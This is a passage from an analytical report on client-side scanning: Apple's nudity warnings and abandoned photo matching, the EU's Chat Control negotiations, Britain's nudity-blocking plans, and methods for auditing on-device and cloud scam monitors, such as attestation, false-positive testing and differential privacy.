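The first version checked only still images in Messages, and parents had to turn it on. It now covers video, AirDrop (which sends files between nearby devices), shared photo albums and live FaceTime calls. Apple (2025) began applying child-appropriate default settings before parents finished setting up an account. According to Fox 5 NY's *iOS 26 will let parents manage who their kids text*, the 2025 changes extended default protection to teenagers aged 13 to 17, regardless of how their accounts were created. Apple now lists the feature as on by default for everyone under 18, though parents can turn it off.

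Adults can turn on a similar feature called Sensitive Content Warning. If it detects nudity during a FaceTime call, the phone pauses the sound and picture, and the user can resume or hang up. MacRumors reports that the feature gives only one such warning per call. 9to5Mac's *FaceTime in iOS 26 will freeze your call if someone starts undressing* reported that live-call detection seemed to apply to adults as well as children while Apple was testing it in July 2025. A false positive interrupts both people, and the other person may wonder what the phone detected.

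Since iOS 27 came out in 2026, the feature has also checked for gore and violence, though not in live calls. This is a bigger change in subject matter than any recorded for Google's scam detection. Apple announced the change, and many parents will welcome it. But violence is harder to judge than nudity, since news footage of a war or a police shooting may be just as bloody as a video made to shock. A 16-year-old can view such footage after the warnings, while a younger child may need a parent's permission.

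Since 2024, if the family has set a parental controls passcode, a child under 13 can't open a picture flagged for nudity until a parent enters the passcode. Apple doesn't notify the parent about the picture, so a child who decides not to open it can keep it private. A child who wants to see it has to tell the parent that the phone flagged something. For a child who is frightened of her parents, this is better than an automatic notice because she can decide not to ask. The drawback is that she can no longer open a wrongly flagged picture and accept that her parents will be notified.

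When the phone detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, the child can also choose to report the sender to Apple, which may pass the report to the police. Rijo describes an Australian version from 2024 in which the report included the messages just before and after the picture and both people's contact details. Such a report could stop an abuser, but a teenager could also use it against a former boyfriend after a consensual exchange.

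Other companies' apps can also use Apple's nudity detector. Apple's licence forbids those apps from sending the detector's results off the device, but an app has to receive a result to act on it, so this protection depends on Apple catching apps that break the rule.

Apple does not appear to have published a false positive rate or recall for the nudity detector. It gave detailed figures for the photo matching, which could have led to arrests. Apple should publish figures for the nudity detector too, because it is on by default for children. Figures for different skin colours and for medical or family photos are particularly needed.

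### The argument in "Bugs in Our Pockets"

Two months after Apple's announcement, Abelson and colleagues published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, the best-known argument against client-side scanning. The argument has four main premises.

1. The scanner runs on the user's own device, so it can reach material that she never shares. A server can scan only what people send to it. Apple would have scanned only photos on their way to iCloud, but Abelson and colleagues argue that it could have included everything else on the phone with a small change.
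2. The list of targets can change without the public knowing. Nobody can publish abuse images to show what the scanner looks for, and the hashes don't reveal it. Someone could add a picture of a protest or a religious leader, and users would have no direct way to notice.
3. Governments can compel the change. The European Union, Britain and Australia already had laws that could force companies to search for new things, according to the paper, and less democratic countries have fewer limits. Apple had given in to pressure before. It moved Chinese users' iCloud data to centres run by a state-owned company, and removed a voting app made by the Russian opposition.
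4. The scanner covers everyone, without a warrant or any suspicion. An ordinary American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, which discourages the police from using it casually. Searching one more phone with a scanner costs almost nothing.

If this is true, law and company policy are the only protection against mass surveillance, and a public frightened by a terrorist attack may accept changes to both. Abelson and colleagues also doubt the benefit, because offenders can study the scanner on their own phones and learn to avoid it. They conclude that a scanner on every device is too dangerous to deploy.

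The paper argues that even a careful design can't control what a later government asks for. This concern applies even if Apple has good intentions and designed its system well. The paper praises Apple for publishing its design and describes the design as the work of some of the best people in the field.

### The best replies

Apple had anticipated much of this. Under its plan, a government that wanted to find people with a protest photo would have to get the photo onto lists in two countries. Apple would publish a code that let users confirm they all had the same list, and outside auditors could check how Apple had made the list. Even if the photo got onto Apple's list, Apple's reviewers would see that it showed a protest and not report it. Apple also promised to refuse any request to search for other material.

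These safeguards would make a secret change quite difficult, but they offer less protection against a public law requiring Apple to accept a national list and setting what its reviewers must report. Abelson and colleagues also note that allied governments, such as those of Russia and Belarus, could submit the same hashes, so using two lists protects users only if the governments behind them have different aims.

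Levy and Robinson reply that operating systems and antivirus software already have more power over a device than a scanner would. If a government can force Apple to misuse a scanner, it can presumably force Apple to build one. This is a good objection to the claim that Apple's plan would have created a wholly new danger. But a company can more easily resist an order to build a surveillance system than an order to add one picture to a system that already works. Once the scanner existed, Apple could also no longer argue that the search was technically impossible.

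Levy and Robinson also think critics exaggerate the problem of evasion. Offenders who trade images may well modify their phones, but a child who is being groomed has no reason to disable the software that protects her. Researchers can fool perceptual hashes in experiments, but Levy and Robinson knew of no real attack in more than a decade of use on servers. But offenders may not have needed to attack the hashes if they could move to services that didn't scan.

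Levy and Robinson address false positives by pointing to the checks that follow a match. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 to local police. That year, police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and protected more than 8,700 children. Reports can probably do a lot of good, though Levy and Robinson admit they can't say how many of the arrests resulted from them. Because the agency did not pass most reports to local police, checks by Apple's reviewers and NCMEC would have been important.

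Child-protection groups argue that warning only the user doesn't protect children when one offender sends an abuse image to another. Both users want to see the image, and the child in it isn't using either phone. In August 2023, Sarah Gardner, who leads the campaign group Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple that finding these images respects the privacy of the people in them. When people still trade images of a victim's abuse years later, leaving those images in circulation violates her privacy too, so the choice isn't simply between safety and privacy.

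Gardner asked Apple to detect and remove such images and to give users a good way to report them. Apple has partly met the second request with its reporting option for children. The News International's *Apple's iOS 27 child safety overhaul* (2026) reports that Gardner held her fifth protest outside Apple's headquarters in June 2026, while Apple presented its new parental controls inside.

In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action brought by victims over abuse images on iCloud, but said the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act, according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. A separate case brought by West Virginia will continue in state court, Douglas (2026) reported that month in *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*.

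### Apple's reasons for giving up

Apple paused the photo matching in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. According to Cult of Mac, Apple said at the time, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data." Erik Neuenschwander, the company's director of user privacy and child safety, gave a fuller explanation in a reply to Gardner (Apple, 2023).

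Neuenschwander wrote that Apple had concluded it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. He said scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It could lead to demands to search messages, or to search for political and religious material, and other governments might want their own versions. He also mentioned innocent parents on other platforms who had got into trouble for sharing normal pictures of their babies.

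Much of this is the critics' argument, including the question of how users could know that Apple had not reconfigured the tool. In 2021 Apple answered that question by pointing to its two lists, published code and outside auditors. Neuenschwander didn't explain why these safeguards were no longer enough. Apple may have decided that they worked against secret changes but not against legal orders, or it may mainly have wanted to end a damaging controversy.

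The risk of flagging innocent baby photos is a weak reason for abandoning Apple's system. Classifiers that try to recognise abuse in new pictures typically make that mistake, but Apple's system looked for copies of known abuse images. A new photo of a baby could match one only by accident, and an account would need about 30 such matches before anyone at Apple saw them. The risk of demands to scan for other material is a much better reason, because greater accuracy would not remove it.

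### Applying the objections to a user-only monitor

Abelson and colleagues write that their analysis holds no matter who receives the scanner's result, which seems too strong. Some of their premises apply to Communication Safety and to scam monitors that warn only the user, but they imply a different danger in those cases.

A user-only monitor runs on the user's own device, often with access to more private material than Apple's photo matching would have had. It also monitors people whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Adding software that handles pictures from strangers can introduce security flaws that an attacker could exploit, even if the monitor reports to nobody.

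Apple can also change what Communication Safety targets with a software update, as the addition of violence shows. The system has no list of images to audit, and nobody can tell from the millions of learned numbers in its classifier what it will flag. But users can see its verdicts, so anyone can test it by sending pictures to a child's account. The photo matching would have hidden its verdicts from the phone's owner, so a secret new target would be easier to discover in Communication Safety, if someone thought to test for it.

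The idea that governments can force a change has become less hypothetical. In July, Lovejoy's *Safety regulator says Apple needs to do more to combat sextortion* (2026) reported that a regulator wanted Apple to do more against blackmail with sexual images. In September, Britain's culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the government would require companies to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices, according to MacDailyNews' *UK to force Apple, Google to block nude images on kids' devices* (2026). AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) objected that Apple already had strong tools for this. But the proposed law seems to go further, because Apple lets teenagers view or send a picture after warning them.

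A government that wanted to use Communication Safety to find everyone who shares pictures of a protest would have to change what the system looks for and also gain access to its results, as with Google's Enhanced protection. Apple's photo matching already had a way to send results off the phone, so a government would only have had to change what it looked for. This is the strongest reason to treat the two systems differently. But a government that only wanted to keep people from seeing the protest would not need the results. It could order Apple to blur the pictures and remove the option to view them.

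## The European Union's proposal to scan messages for child sexual abuse

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced messaging services to check private messages for child sexual abuse. Critics call it "Chat Control". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on the final text, but they had not done so as of 5 December 2026. Both rejected the Commission's plan for compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. They are now mainly arguing about voluntary scanning, which some companies already carry out on messages they can read.

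### What a detection order would do

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would require every messaging or hosting service to assess the risk that people use it to share abuse images or to groom children (approach them online in order to abuse them). The service would then have to reduce that risk and report to a national authority. If a significant risk remained, the authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order, which would compel the service to look for abuse.

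The court would have to decide that the reasons for the order outweighed the harm to everyone affected. Each order would apply to a service, or part of one, rather than to a suspect, although the Commission described the orders as targeted. A risk counted as significant if people were likely to be using the service for abuse "to an appreciable extent" despite its precautions, and had done so in the past 12 months. Almost any large messaging app would probably meet that test, so one order could cover millions of people who were not suspects.

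An order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 months for grooming. The service could choose its own detection software or get it free from a new agency, the EU Centre. The Centre would also supply the data needed to recognise abuse, such as hashes of known images. It would check the services' reports and forward those without obvious mistakes to national police and Europol, the EU's police agency.

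These duties applied whatever technology a service used. Since a service with end-to-end encryption can't read its users' messages, it could obey an order only by removing the encryption or using client-side scanning. The scanning would have resembled Apple's plan, but a company under an order couldn't have dropped it when critics objected, as Apple did.

### Known images, new images and conversations

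| Target | How software looks for it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | Compares hashes with a list of confirmed abuse images | An unrelated picture matches, or the list contains an error |
| New images | A classifier estimates whether a picture shows abuse | A medical or family photo looks like abuse |
| Grooming | A model looks for suspicious patterns in messages | A harmless conversation includes secrets, flattery or talk about sex |

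The Commission considered requiring services to look only for known images, but decided against it because these images may have circulated for years, so finding them does little for children who are being abused now. A new image can lead the police to a child who still needs rescuing, and detecting grooming might prevent the abuse altogether. But both kinds of detection are more likely than searches for known images to lead to false accusations.

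Text is the hardest to judge because software can't compare a conversation with a list of confirmed examples, and the meaning of the words depends on who wrote them. "Don't tell your mum" could come from an abuser or from a father planning a birthday party. To tell the difference, a model may need information about both people's ages, their relationship and what they have said to each other in person.

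Grooming also has a lot in common with a romance scam. In both, a stranger spends days or weeks gaining someone's trust, often suggests moving to another app, and eventually asks for something. The models Sun and colleagues tested had trouble following how the risk grew in scam conversations, and there is little reason to think grooming would be easier. A phone could look for either with much the same design if its model were trained on different examples.

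The Commission admitted that detecting grooming was generally the most intrusive kind of scanning. It therefore limited orders to detect grooming to conversations in which at least one user is a child. But a service can apply that limit only if it knows which users are children, so it might have to check everyone's age.

The Commission cited Microsoft's figure of 88% accuracy for its grooming detector as evidence that the technology worked. The Commission explained that human reviewers would reject 12 of every 100 conversations the tool flagged. The figure therefore measures precision, the share of flagged conversations that reviewers would confirm, and not how many groomers the tool missed. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 42% on a service where grooming was ten times rarer.

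### What a wrong report can do

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video consultation, and his Android phone automatically copied them to Google's cloud. Two days later, Google disabled his account. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022, calling the father Mark. She wrote that he lost his email, contacts and family photos, as well as his phone number, because Google was also his phone company.

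Google reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Google refused to restore Mark's account even after the police cleared him.

Google did this scanning in the cloud, so we can't tell from this case how often a model on a phone would make the same mistake. But the harm came from what Google and the police did after the scan flagged Mark's photos, and it would have been much the same if software on his phone had flagged them and reported him. A system that searched only for known images would almost certainly not have flagged them. Hill wrote that a human moderator would have looked at the photos before Google reported him, so human review doesn't catch every mistake.

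The Commission's proposal would have given someone like Mark more rights. He could have complained to the service and the national authority, and gone to court. The service would also have had to tell him about the report once the EU Centre rejected it as clearly unfounded. Otherwise, it would have had to tell him after three months, or later if the Centre asked for a longer delay, so he could still have been under suspicion for months without knowing it.

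In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC, the American child-safety organisation, and found that 99,375 of them, about 48%, did not involve a crime under German law. This is a share of reports, not a false positive rate. Not all of these reports were software errors, since a picture may be illegal in the United States but legal in Germany.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020, according to data obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed abuse material in 852 cases and classed 471 as false positives. More than two-thirds of the reports fell into neither group. A critic who counts every unconfirmed report as wrong could therefore claim an error rate of 80%, while a supporter who counts only the false positives could claim 11%.

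### The case for scanning

Police and children's organisations still consider these reports essential. The Commission counted over 21 million worldwide in 2020, more than a million of them related to EU countries. Police forces told the Commission that reports from American companies were among their most important sources. Even if half the German reports were useless, the other half came to more than 100,000 possible crimes in a year. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reported that in March 2026 Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed "grave concerns" that the legal permission for voluntary scanning would soon end.

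Gardner argued to Apple that abused children have a right to privacy too, and this applies equally to pictures sent in messages. Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, complained that protection had fallen behind the growth in online abuse while politicians failed to agree. Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, defended detection orders, arguing that the long procedure for issuing one includes several checks.

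Some of the supporting evidence is poor. The EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, said in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that the lapse in voluntary scanning had caused "as many as 55,000" missed reports a day. That would be about 20 million a year, nearly the worldwide total for 2020. Only about one report in 20 concerned the EU that year, so the figure may be a worldwide one. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), Spain's representative pointed out that campaigners had found over 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This is appalling, but if campaigners could find the videos, they were presumably public, and finding them did not require scanning private messages.

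### Necessity and proportionality

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications, but it allows the law to limit that right only if the limit is necessary, is proportionate to a legitimate aim, and leaves the essence of the right intact. Nobody disputes that protecting children is a legitimate aim.

A measure is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would work as well. The Commission argued that voluntary scanning had failed, since a handful of companies sent most of the reports and many did nothing. It also argued that scanning is often the only way to detect grooming. Opponents prefer police investigations of suspects and easier ways for children to report abuse. These methods are less intrusive, but they would probably miss some of the children who never tell anyone.

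In July 2022 the EU's data protection authorities warned in a joint opinion that the proposal might endanger ordinary people more than criminals. They feared that it could lead to the scanning of virtually everyone's communications, and recommended removing grooming detection from the law. In an open letter in July 2023, scientists argued that with billions of messages sent a day, even good software would produce enormous numbers of false alarms, many of them triggered by intimate pictures that adults had legally sent each other. In December 2026, nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

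The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the proposal, but an earlier judgment counts against it. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the court allowed governments to order the automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only when they face a serious threat to national security. The content of messages usually reveals more than such data, and child abuse, however serious, isn't a threat to national security. The Commission cited the same judgment for the point that governments can have a duty to act against crimes that harm children, but such a duty doesn't establish that scanning everyone's messages is lawful.

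### How compulsory scanning became voluntary

The Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. Detection would remain compulsory, but a judge would have to approve each order, and the order would have to cover particular suspects. End-to-end encrypted messages would be excluded.

The Council took two years longer. Denmark, which chaired its meetings in the second half of 2025, proposed compulsory scanning for known and new images on high-risk services. In October, it dropped the idea because too few governments supported it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the opposition to concerns about users' rights and cyber security, and to doubts that accurate enough technology existed.

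On 26 November 2025, EU governments agreed on a position without detection orders. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) notes that services would still have to assess their risks, and that authorities could order them to remove or block illegal material. Companies would get permanent permission to scan messages voluntarily. Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible, said he was disappointed by the weaker text, according to Agence Europe's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*.

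Making scanning voluntary would remove a protection for users as well as a duty on companies. In 2022 the Commission argued that scanning affects people's rights so much that the decision to do it in principle "cannot be left to the providers". Under the Council's text, a company could decide to scan all its users without asking a judge or having any evidence against them.

The scanning might also not be entirely voluntary. Under the Council's text, scanning counts as a way for a service to reduce its risk, and the authorities take it into account when they decide how risky the service is. Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* reports critics' fear that companies would scan more to protect themselves from liability. High-risk services could also have to help develop detection technology.

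### Where the law stands in December 2026

Companies that scan messages in the EU need an exception from the ePrivacy Directive, the same law that raises doubts about Google's call monitor. A temporary exception has existed since 2021, but it covers only child sexual abuse, so companies can't rely on it to detect scams.

The exception was due to end on 3 April 2026. According to European Interest's *Parliament supports extending voluntary online child sexual abuse rules*, the Parliament first voted by 458 to 103 to extend it until August 2027. But the Parliament and the Council couldn't agree on the details, and the exception expired. For over three months, companies had no clear legal basis for this scanning.

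On 9 July the Parliament approved a new exception, amended to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council accepted this on 23 July to restore the permission quickly, as CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) explains, but said its decision didn't settle its position on the permanent law. In a statement published in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France objected that the exclusion was very broad and came before an expert group had finished its plan for dealing with encryption.

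The new exception lasts until 3 April 2028 and covers grooming as well as images. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists the companies that scan as Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people. From February 2027, companies using the exception must publish their error rates and numbers of false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). No comparable rule applies to the makers of scam detectors.

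The permanent law is still under negotiation. The table shows the main positions.

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, November 2026 | Council, since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to scan | A court or independent authority | A judge | The company |
| Whose messages | Everyone's on the service, or on part of it | Those of particular suspects | Those of any user |
| What the software looks for | Known images, new images and grooming | Known images | Disputed among governments |
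| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | Provisionally excluded, but now in doubt |

According to a leaked German diplomatic cable from 18 November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, while some others would allow them to look only for known images. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, was considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups. Ireland denied having contacted them.

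In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. But Reuter reports that Ireland has since proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Messaging services would not have to scan messages on users' phones, but the rules would no longer clearly prohibit it.

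Another idea under discussion would combine permanent voluntary scanning with detection orders broader than the Parliament wants. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this "ridiculous", arguing that adding measures to mass surveillance is hardly a compromise with its opponents. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next negotiation with the Parliament is due on 8 December. If that negotiation fails, the temporary exception will continue.

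### Britain's plan to block nude images

Britain has focused on what children can do with their phones. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ministers would encourage Apple and Google to build nudity blocking into their operating systems. Adults would have to prove their age before taking or viewing nude pictures. By September 2026, the government was planning to make blocking compulsory on children's devices.

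The phone could enforce this without reporting anyone, so a false positive wouldn't lead the police to investigate a father. It could still stop a 15-year-old from sending a doctor a picture of a rash, and she couldn't override the block as she can Apple's current warnings. The age check would also affect adults, who might have to show identification to use their cameras without restrictions.

Britain already has a law similar to the EU's proposed detection orders. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. While Parliament was debating the act, a minister said that Ofcom could do this only where it was technically feasible.

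### Whether voluntary monitors lead to compulsory ones

The EU provides some evidence that voluntary scanning can lead to compulsory scanning. The Commission argued for compulsory scanning by pointing to the limits of voluntary scanning, and used figures from Microsoft's voluntary tool to argue that grooming detection was accurate. When Denmark gave up on detection orders, it described the voluntary approach as a "stepping stone" and asked for a clause under which the Commission would later reconsider compulsory scanning. Euronews (2025) reported that Breyer called the resulting text a "Trojan Horse". The clause supports his suspicion, although any new obligation would still need a new law.

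Britain is a closer precedent for monitors on phones. In nine months, ministers went from encouraging companies to block nude images to planning to require it. Apple's nudity warnings had already been working for years, which made it hard to claim that phones couldn't recognise nudity. But ministers were responding to the abuse and blackmail of children, and might have demanded the same thing if Apple had never introduced the warnings.

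But other evidence shows that a government can propose mandatory scanning without a working example, and that having one doesn't guarantee the mandate will be adopted. The Commission proposed scanning encrypted messages when no major encrypted service was doing so voluntarily. After years of voluntary scanning on servers, EU governments still rejected compulsory scanning, and in 2026 the Parliament narrowed the voluntary permission by excluding encrypted messages.

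A voluntary monitor probably matters most when a government already wants to act. Several EU governments doubted that the technology was good enough, and Britain can use its power over private messages only if doing so is technically feasible. Scam detectors weaken both obstacles because they already analyse encrypted chats on ordinary phones. They don't show that a phone can reliably recognise grooming, but a minister might not wait for proof if hundreds of millions of phones already had the software.

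## How a monitor of private conversations could be audited

An audit of a monitor has to establish what data leaves the phone, which model the phone is running, how often the model misses scams and flags innocent conversations, and whether the monitor does anything besides its declared task. A monitor can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, a phone could keep every word private while its monitor flagged half of all calls from hospitals.

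### What leaves the phone

The simplest test is to watch the phone's network traffic. An auditor connects the phone to the internet through a computer that records the time, size and destination of everything the phone sends. She then calls the phone many times, sometimes having an ordinary conversation and sometimes reading a script that causes an alert. If the phone regularly sends more data after alerts than after ordinary calls, information about the verdict is probably leaving the phone. This test would have been good at detecting the transcripts that ixi-O sent to a server, because longer calls would have produced larger uploads.

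The test is much worse at ruling out a leak. Encryption usually hides what the traffic contains, and the monitor's verdict is small enough to fit in any routine message. The phone could also send the verdict a week later with a batch of crash reports. An auditor can learn more from a modified phone that shows her the data before it is encrypted, although some apps won't run on a modified phone.

An auditor can also plant false information and wait for someone to use it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how HD Moore put fake secrets into requests to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to such companies, then disconnected three providers. An auditor could read out a fake password during a test call. If someone later tried it, she would have strong evidence of a leak, but she would learn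 little if nobody did, because a company might keep the conversation without trying the password.

Public code lets an auditor look for every route by which data could leave the phone, including rarely used ones. But she also needs to know that the phone runs the published code. The best evidence is a reproducible build, where anyone can compile the code and get a file identical to the one on the phone.

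The operating system can also limit where data goes. Android's Private Compute Core separates features that handle sensitive data, such as microphone audio, from the rest of the system. These features have no direct internet access and must go through Private Compute Services, an app with public code that offers a few narrow functions, such as downloading a new model. AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, has the same restriction. An auditor can therefore concentrate on Private Compute Services.

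The words of a conversation are better protected than the model's verdict on whether it is suspicious, because the model has to pass that verdict to the Phone app, which displays the alert and can use the internet like any other app. An audit therefore has to trace the verdict from the model to the screen and check every program that receives it. It should also establish how Google produces its monthly count of suspicious calls and texts.

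### Which model is running

A maker can sign a model file with a secret key, so that the phone rejects any file without a valid signature. This stops a criminal from replacing the model, but the maker could still sign a special version for one country or one journalist.

A public release log makes it harder to hide a special version of the monitor made for one person, such as a journalist. The maker computes a fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to a list that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. If phones accept only listed versions, the journalist's version must be listed too. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company already makes the software files for Android and Private Compute Core available for public inspection.

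A fingerprint doesn't reveal what a model does. A new one shows a researcher only that the model has changed, and she needs both versions to find out how. The log also has to cover the threshold, the trigger and any written instructions, because changes to these can alter which calls the monitor flags, and the maker may keep them in settings files separate from the model.

### Remote attestation, step by step

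For the messages that Google analyses in the cloud, an auditor can't take the machine apart as she can a phone, so she needs remote attestation, the hardware's evidence of which software a server is running. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed Google's system for the security company NCC Group, which Google had hired. At the time, it worked like this:

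1. Google put the fingerprint of each server program in a public ledger before using the program.
2. The program started inside an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The processor signed a report containing the program's fingerprint.
3. Borg Prime, which manages tasks across Google's network, checked the report. If everything matched, it gave the server a temporary token.
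4. The phone encrypted its request with a key built into its software. Another Google system, Keystore, held the matching private key and would use it only for a server with a valid token.
5. The server passed the request to other servers that had been through similar checks, and eventually to Google's AI chips.

Cloudflare or Fastly, two outside companies, relayed the traffic so that Google's servers couldn't see the phone's internet address.

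These steps protect users well against a rogue employee. To copy users' data, the employee would have to compromise Borg Prime, Keystore or the AI chips, and Google's procedures for managing each are meant to stop any one insider from doing so. The steps protect users much less against Google itself. Anderson and colleagues explain that Google could have Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that copied everyone's data. They consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips, which have to process readable words. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for a modern AI model.

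### What the reviewers could and couldn't check

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days on the review. They reported 11 problems and rated three of them medium risk and none high risk. One problem was that Google might have been able to identify a user by comparing the time her phone asked for access with the time a request arrived. Google replied that the large number of simultaneous users makes this difficult.

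The review excluded the phone apps that use the service, so it can't show what Google Messages sends. It also excluded the AMD hardware platform that protects some of the servers. The consultants had to rely on Google's staff for some checks. Staff shared a screen to demonstrate that a crashing program didn't save its memory. The consultants couldn't confirm that user data never reached any other program. They also weren't sure the log covered all the settings files that matter for security.

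The biggest limitation was that an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems. Anderson and colleagues write that, in effect, "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google" could check whether anyone had compromised the service.

Google has since tried to change this. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September the company published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Phones will be able to check the software before sending any personal data. If outsiders can inspect the same evidence, these measures would close much of the gap that NCC Group found.

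In the same announcement, Google said it plans to add a lasting memory to the service, which gives auditors something new to check. The service used to erase everything when a task ended. The memory would be encrypted with keys that only the user's devices hold. Google hasn't said it will use this memory for scam detection. Doing so could help with scams that develop over weeks, but the servers would then store information about private conversations.

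An audit of a similar WhatsApp service shows how attestation can fail. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them severe. The servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the software's fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used those settings to load code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Nothing in the attestation reports tied them to a particular connection, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its report and keys to run a fake server indefinitely.

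Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed both problems before launch. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work if the builders get hundreds of details right. But the flawed version would also have given users a valid attestation, so attestation needs outside review as well as good hardware. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also question whether enclaves solve the problem for encrypted messaging. They are less concerned about AI that stays entirely on the phone.

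A public log can help even after the event. Miller explains that an auditor can match the hardware's certificate with the fingerprint of the public code, and can use saved certificates to check later what ran on a particular day. Using more than one hardware supplier should also help. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running part of Apple's private AI service on Google's cloud, with attestation based on hardware from two independent companies.

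### How often the monitor is wrong

Attestation can prove that a phone or server runs a particular model, but not that the model works well. To measure how well it works, an auditor could buy ordinary phones, turn on the monitor and play recorded conversations to them over real calls. If she buys the phones anonymously, the maker can't easily give her a better version of the monitor than other customers get.

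An auditor would need many innocent calls to show that a monitor rarely raises false alarms. If it raises none in *n* innocent test calls, she can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 calls without a false alarm. If each call took three minutes, 50 phones could run them all in 30 hours. It would be harder to find 30,000 realistic innocent calls whose participants had all agreed to their use.

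The auditor should keep the test calls secret, or the maker could train the model on them and get a score that is a poor measure of how it handles new calls. She should also replace some of them regularly, because scams change. She should report results separately by language, accent and age, since the published scam benchmarks provide very little evidence about such groups. Each group needs a large test. If only 300 of the innocent calls are in Tamil and none causes an alert, the false positive rate for Tamil speakers could still be as high as 1%.

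A maker may want to keep its model secret from an auditor, who may also want to keep her test secret from the maker. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside a hardware enclave, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. The hardware then signs the result together with evidence of which model produced it. If that model's fingerprint matches the fingerprint of the model on users' phones, the published score applies to the model they have. The test would still miss problems elsewhere in the monitor, such as a trigger that fails to start it.

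Google has instead cited comparisons of whole phones. It commissioned Leviathan Security Group's *2025 Mobile Platform Fraud Prevention Assessment* (2025), which examined phones from Samsung, Apple, Google and Xiaomi for 30 days on one American network and ranked a Pixel first. When Google cited the result, it usefully warned readers that the evaluation was "funded". Google's *Android Security* cites a second funded evaluation, of newer phones, which also put a Pixel first. Both evaluations covered only default protections, so neither tested the Pixel's optional call monitor.

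The method has weaknesses too. In Leviathan Security Group's *2023 Competitive Security Feature Review* (2023), the testers sensibly moved one phone number between four phones every 30 days, so that each phone had a number with the same history of spam. But each phone then faced a different month's scams, and some months may have been easier than others. Such a comparison can help someone choose a phone, but it does not replace a false positive rate.

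### Error counts that hide each user

Test calls never fully match real ones, so an auditor would also want to know what happens on users' phones. Differential privacy can provide some statistics without exposing anyone. It adds random noise so that the published result would be nearly as likely if any one person's answer were different.

Suppose a maker wants to know how many users dismissed a scam alert this week by tapping "Not a scam". Each phone secretly tosses a virtual coin. If it lands on heads, the phone reports the true answer. If it lands on tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. About a quarter of all phones will therefore report "yes" by chance, and the maker can correct for this:

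estimated dismissals = 2 × (number of "yes" reports − number of phones ÷ 4)

If 20,000 of a million phones had a dismissed alert, about 260,000 would report "yes", and the formula gives 2 × (260,000 − 250,000) = 20,000. One phone's report reveals little, because a "yes" from a particular woman's phone raises the probability that she dismissed an alert from 2% to only about 6%.

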